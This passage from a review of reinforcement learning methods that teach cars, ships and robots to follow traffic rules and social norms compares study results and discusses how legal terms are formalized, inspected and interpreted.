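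With the full-traffic curriculum, the learner reached a positive average reward about 6,000 episodes sooner than one that started with the final task. This was the version without traffic rules, so the faster progress came from training on easier tasks first. By the end, however, average rewards were similar, and the curriculum learner collided slightly more often.

Adding the traffic rules made training steadier when the task changed, and the car reached its goal more often in the final stage. Collisions stayed about the same in one curriculum and became slightly more frequent in the other, despite the rule about safe distance. The rules added both inputs and rewards, so the experiment does not show which helped.

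### Planning for a sign ahead

A car that plans only two seconds ahead may still be overtaking a lorry when it reaches a no-overtaking sign. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* by combining a conventional planner, which proposes paths for the next two seconds, with a neural network that has learned to estimate how well the car will comply with the rule after that. They tested the method on recorded German motorway traffic, adding the signs by hand.

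The learned value of the left lane starts to fall about 70 metres before the sign. A planner without learning starts to avoid that lane at 50 metres. At 25 metres per second, the extra 20 metres give the car 0.8 seconds more to change lanes. But the learned planner received the distance to signs up to 100 metres away, while the other planner detected them only at 50 metres, so some or all of the gain may come from this better information.

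Huang and colleagues ranked three rules in order of priority: keeping a safe distance, obeying the no-overtaking sign, and not driving faster than traffic on the left. But they trained a separate network for each rule and did not test what happens when the rules conflict. They report training curves and maps of the estimated values, but no violation rates and no comparison of learning times with and without the rules.

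### Slowing down for pedestrians

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) applies parts of the UK Highway Code to a model that turns a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction into throttle and steering commands. The model first learned to imitate an automated driver, using about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator.

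In the second phase, a program sampled four possible actions for each image, calculated where each would take the car, and checked the results against rules on speed, following distance and priority for pedestrians and cyclists. It scored each action 1 for every applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for every one it broke, then averaged these scores. It also added a small bonus for compliance and subtracted points for differing from the automated driver's action.

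After imitation alone, the model passed 92.9% of the rule checks but never slowed down for pedestrians when it had to give way. With the best of three reinforcement learning algorithms, it passed 97.6% and slowed down every time. Its score for following distance improved much less, from 0.75 to about 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Dagda and colleagues tested the model on about 3,600 separate images. It did not drive the car, even in the simulator, so an early mistake could not lead to a worse situation later. The test used the same checks as the training reward. A second image model supplied the facts for these checks, such as whether the road was icy, and the results would not show the second model's mistakes. For example, compliance on "icy" roads rose from 43.6% to 100%, but the researchers describe collecting their data in clear and rainy weather, so the second model may have mistaken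 wet roads for icy ones.

### Ships that give way

At sea, the international collision regulations (COLREGs) often require one ship to give way by changing course while the other keeps its course and speed. In *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, Krasowski and Althoff (2024) expressed these rules in temporal logic and built a shield that allows only compliant actions. If the other ship does not follow the rules, an emergency controller takes over.

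They trained a simulated container ship on constructed encounters with one other ship. The table shows the results on new encounters of the same kind, averaged over ten training runs per method.

| Rules during training | Shield during test | Goals reached | Trips with a collision | Violations per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Penalty | No | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
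| None | Yes | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Penalty | Yes | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Penalty and shield | Yes | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The penalty alone reduced violations only slightly. The shield eliminated them, and a ship trained with it reached almost as many goals as one that had learned no rules. Rewards rose at a similar rate with all three training methods, so the rules did not noticeably speed up learning.

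Switching on the shield only after training roughly halved the number of goals reached. Krasowski and Althoff suggest that the shield forced the ships into situations they had rarely encountered in training. Removing a shield after training also caused problems in the Snake experiments, so it seems safest to train and use a robot under the same conditions.

They also tested the ships in 49 encounters based on recorded traffic off the US coast. These encounters were less critical, and adding the shield after training lowered success by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The shielded ships again had no collisions or violations. The method assumes exact knowledge of the other ship's current position and movement, which a real ship would have to estimate with its sensors. These tests did not involve a physical ship. *Sim2Sea* (2026) covers the transfer of learned ship policies from simulation to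 reality.

### Searching for rare encounters

The 49 encounters came from a month of traffic in three large sea areas. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) instead generated difficult encounters during training. A program varies the movements of a second ship, which must also obey the rules, until the learner breaks one. It first looks for movements that make a rule apply, then for those that lower the learner's robustness score. The learner then practises on the encounters the program finds.

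Müller and colleagues compared training on difficult encounters with training on random ones, using the same rewards and ten simulated training runs per method. Training on difficult encounters raised compliance from 78% to about 90% in random test encounters where a give-way rule applied, and from 36% to about 72% in the difficult encounters. But ships trained this way reached their goal in only about 45% of random encounters, compared with 75% for ships trained on random encounters.

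### Keeping to the right among pedestrians

Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot in simulation to follow social customs, then let it drive among real pedestrians. They argue that it is hard to specify exactly how people move around one another but easy to specify what they should not do. To teach the robot to keep right, they penalized it whenever an oncoming person was one to four metres ahead and up to two metres to its right. They used similar penalty zones for overtaking and crossing paths. The penalties depend only on current positions and movements, so the robot needs no automaton to remember earlier events.

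The simulated robots learned to follow the norm in every validation case within 700 episodes. With zones 30% smaller, they took 1,250 episodes, while larger zones could make training unstable. The robots therefore learned the norm sooner when the zones gave a stronger hint, but this does not show that the norm helped them learn to reach their destinations.

Even without the penalty, the robots developed habits, but these did not match human customs. In random encounters between two robots, they favoured keeping right when they met head-on in 90% of cases, but overtaking on the left in only 37%. With the penalty, these figures rose to 98% and 83%. The average delay, compared with driving straight to the goal, rose from 0.27 to 0.31 seconds.

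The physical robot drove to ten random destinations on a university campus, indoors and at walking pace. About ten people per minute came within two metres of it, including students and tourists who were not part of the experiment. A safety driver followed five metres behind and never had to intervene. Chen and colleagues say that the robot generally respected the customs, but they give no count of breaches and did not run a version without the norm for comparison. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) surveys later research that uses deep reinforcement learning for such tasks.

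### Care robots

Makarova and Abbas use a home-care robot only as a motivating example, and Rigley and colleagues tested their medical drone only in a small simulation, so neither study provides evidence from actual care.

A hospital could adapt Chen and colleagues' method for its corridors, perhaps with larger zones around people who walk unsteadily. The method would be harder to use for the curtained bay, where a breach creates new duties. The driving and ship experiments offer little help with such duties. In Peiss and colleagues' simulations, for example, a trip ends as soon as the car collides, so the learner gets no training in what to do after a collision.

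### What an inspector can find

Written rules allow an inspector to check a recorded trip step by step. Manas and Paschke (2023), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, did this without training a learner. One of their rules requires a car to stop at a red light but lets it cross the stop line to make way for an ambulance. In simplified notation, it reads

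G(red light → (stopped before line ∨ (ambulance behind ∧ crossing line)))

Their program reports, for each second, which parts of the formula are true, so an inspector can see when and why a car failed. They tested it on a few prepared scenarios, partly because recorded datasets seldom contain such exceptions. Each check took about 2.7 seconds, which may be too slow for use while driving but would be fast enough after an accident.

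An inspector can also find mistakes in the rule itself. The formula accepts a car that stays at the line and blocks the ambulance, because "stopped before line" is still true. Manas and Paschke count this as a violation, so the formula does not express what they intended. Adding "no ambulance behind" to the condition for stopping would fix the formula. Finding the same mistake in a trained network would require testing it with an ambulance behind the car.

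Overall compliance rates can be misleading because many rules seldom apply. Müller and colleagues' learner with ordinary training complied in 95.7% of random encounters, but a give-way rule applied in only 21% of them, and the learner complied in 78% of those. Dagda and colleagues' model passed 92.9% of checks before it had learned to slow down for pedestrians. An inspector should ask for each rule's compliance rate in the situations where it applies.

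### Vague terms and who defines them

Many legal terms have no agreed numerical meaning. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) gives "safe distance" and "shall give way" as examples from the COLREGs. Engineers have to choose numbers for such terms. Krasowski and Althoff, for example, define a large turn as 20 degrees, and Manas and Paschke count a car as stopped if its speed is at most 0.1 metres per second.

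Choosing how a program combines these numbers also involves a legal judgement. Dagda and colleagues multiply the normal stopping distance by the largest of several factors for conditions such as visibility and the state of the road. If a wet road doubles the distance and fog multiplies it by 1.5, their formula requires twice the normal distance on a wet road in fog, whereas multiplying the two factors together would require three times the normal distance. The formula is their interpretation of the Highway Code, and a court might disagree with it.

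"Reasonable care" is harder still to define because it depends on the circumstances, and no sensor can measure it directly. A hospital robot might stay half a metre away from every patient, as its rule requires, and still be careless if it drives quickly past someone who is about to fall. A rule for unsteady patients would help in that case, but not in other cases that nobody had foreseen.

Someone also has to decide whose interpretation of the rules counts. Bogdoll and colleagues chose how far to reduce the penalty for leaving the lane, and Huang and colleagues chose their own ranking of traffic rules. These choices are reasonable for research, but a company that sells such a car would be making them for everyone on the road. Local customs are easier to accommodate. Chen and colleagues trained one policy to keep left and another to keep right, so an operator can choose the one that suits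 the country.

Traffic law sometimes imposes conflicting duties without setting a priority between them. When three ships meet, the COLREGs can require one of them to hold its course for the second and turn away from the third. Krasowski and Althoff therefore limited their method to two ships, and they want the regulations extended to cover such conflicts. An engineer could program a priority now, but the operators of other ships would have no reason to expect it.
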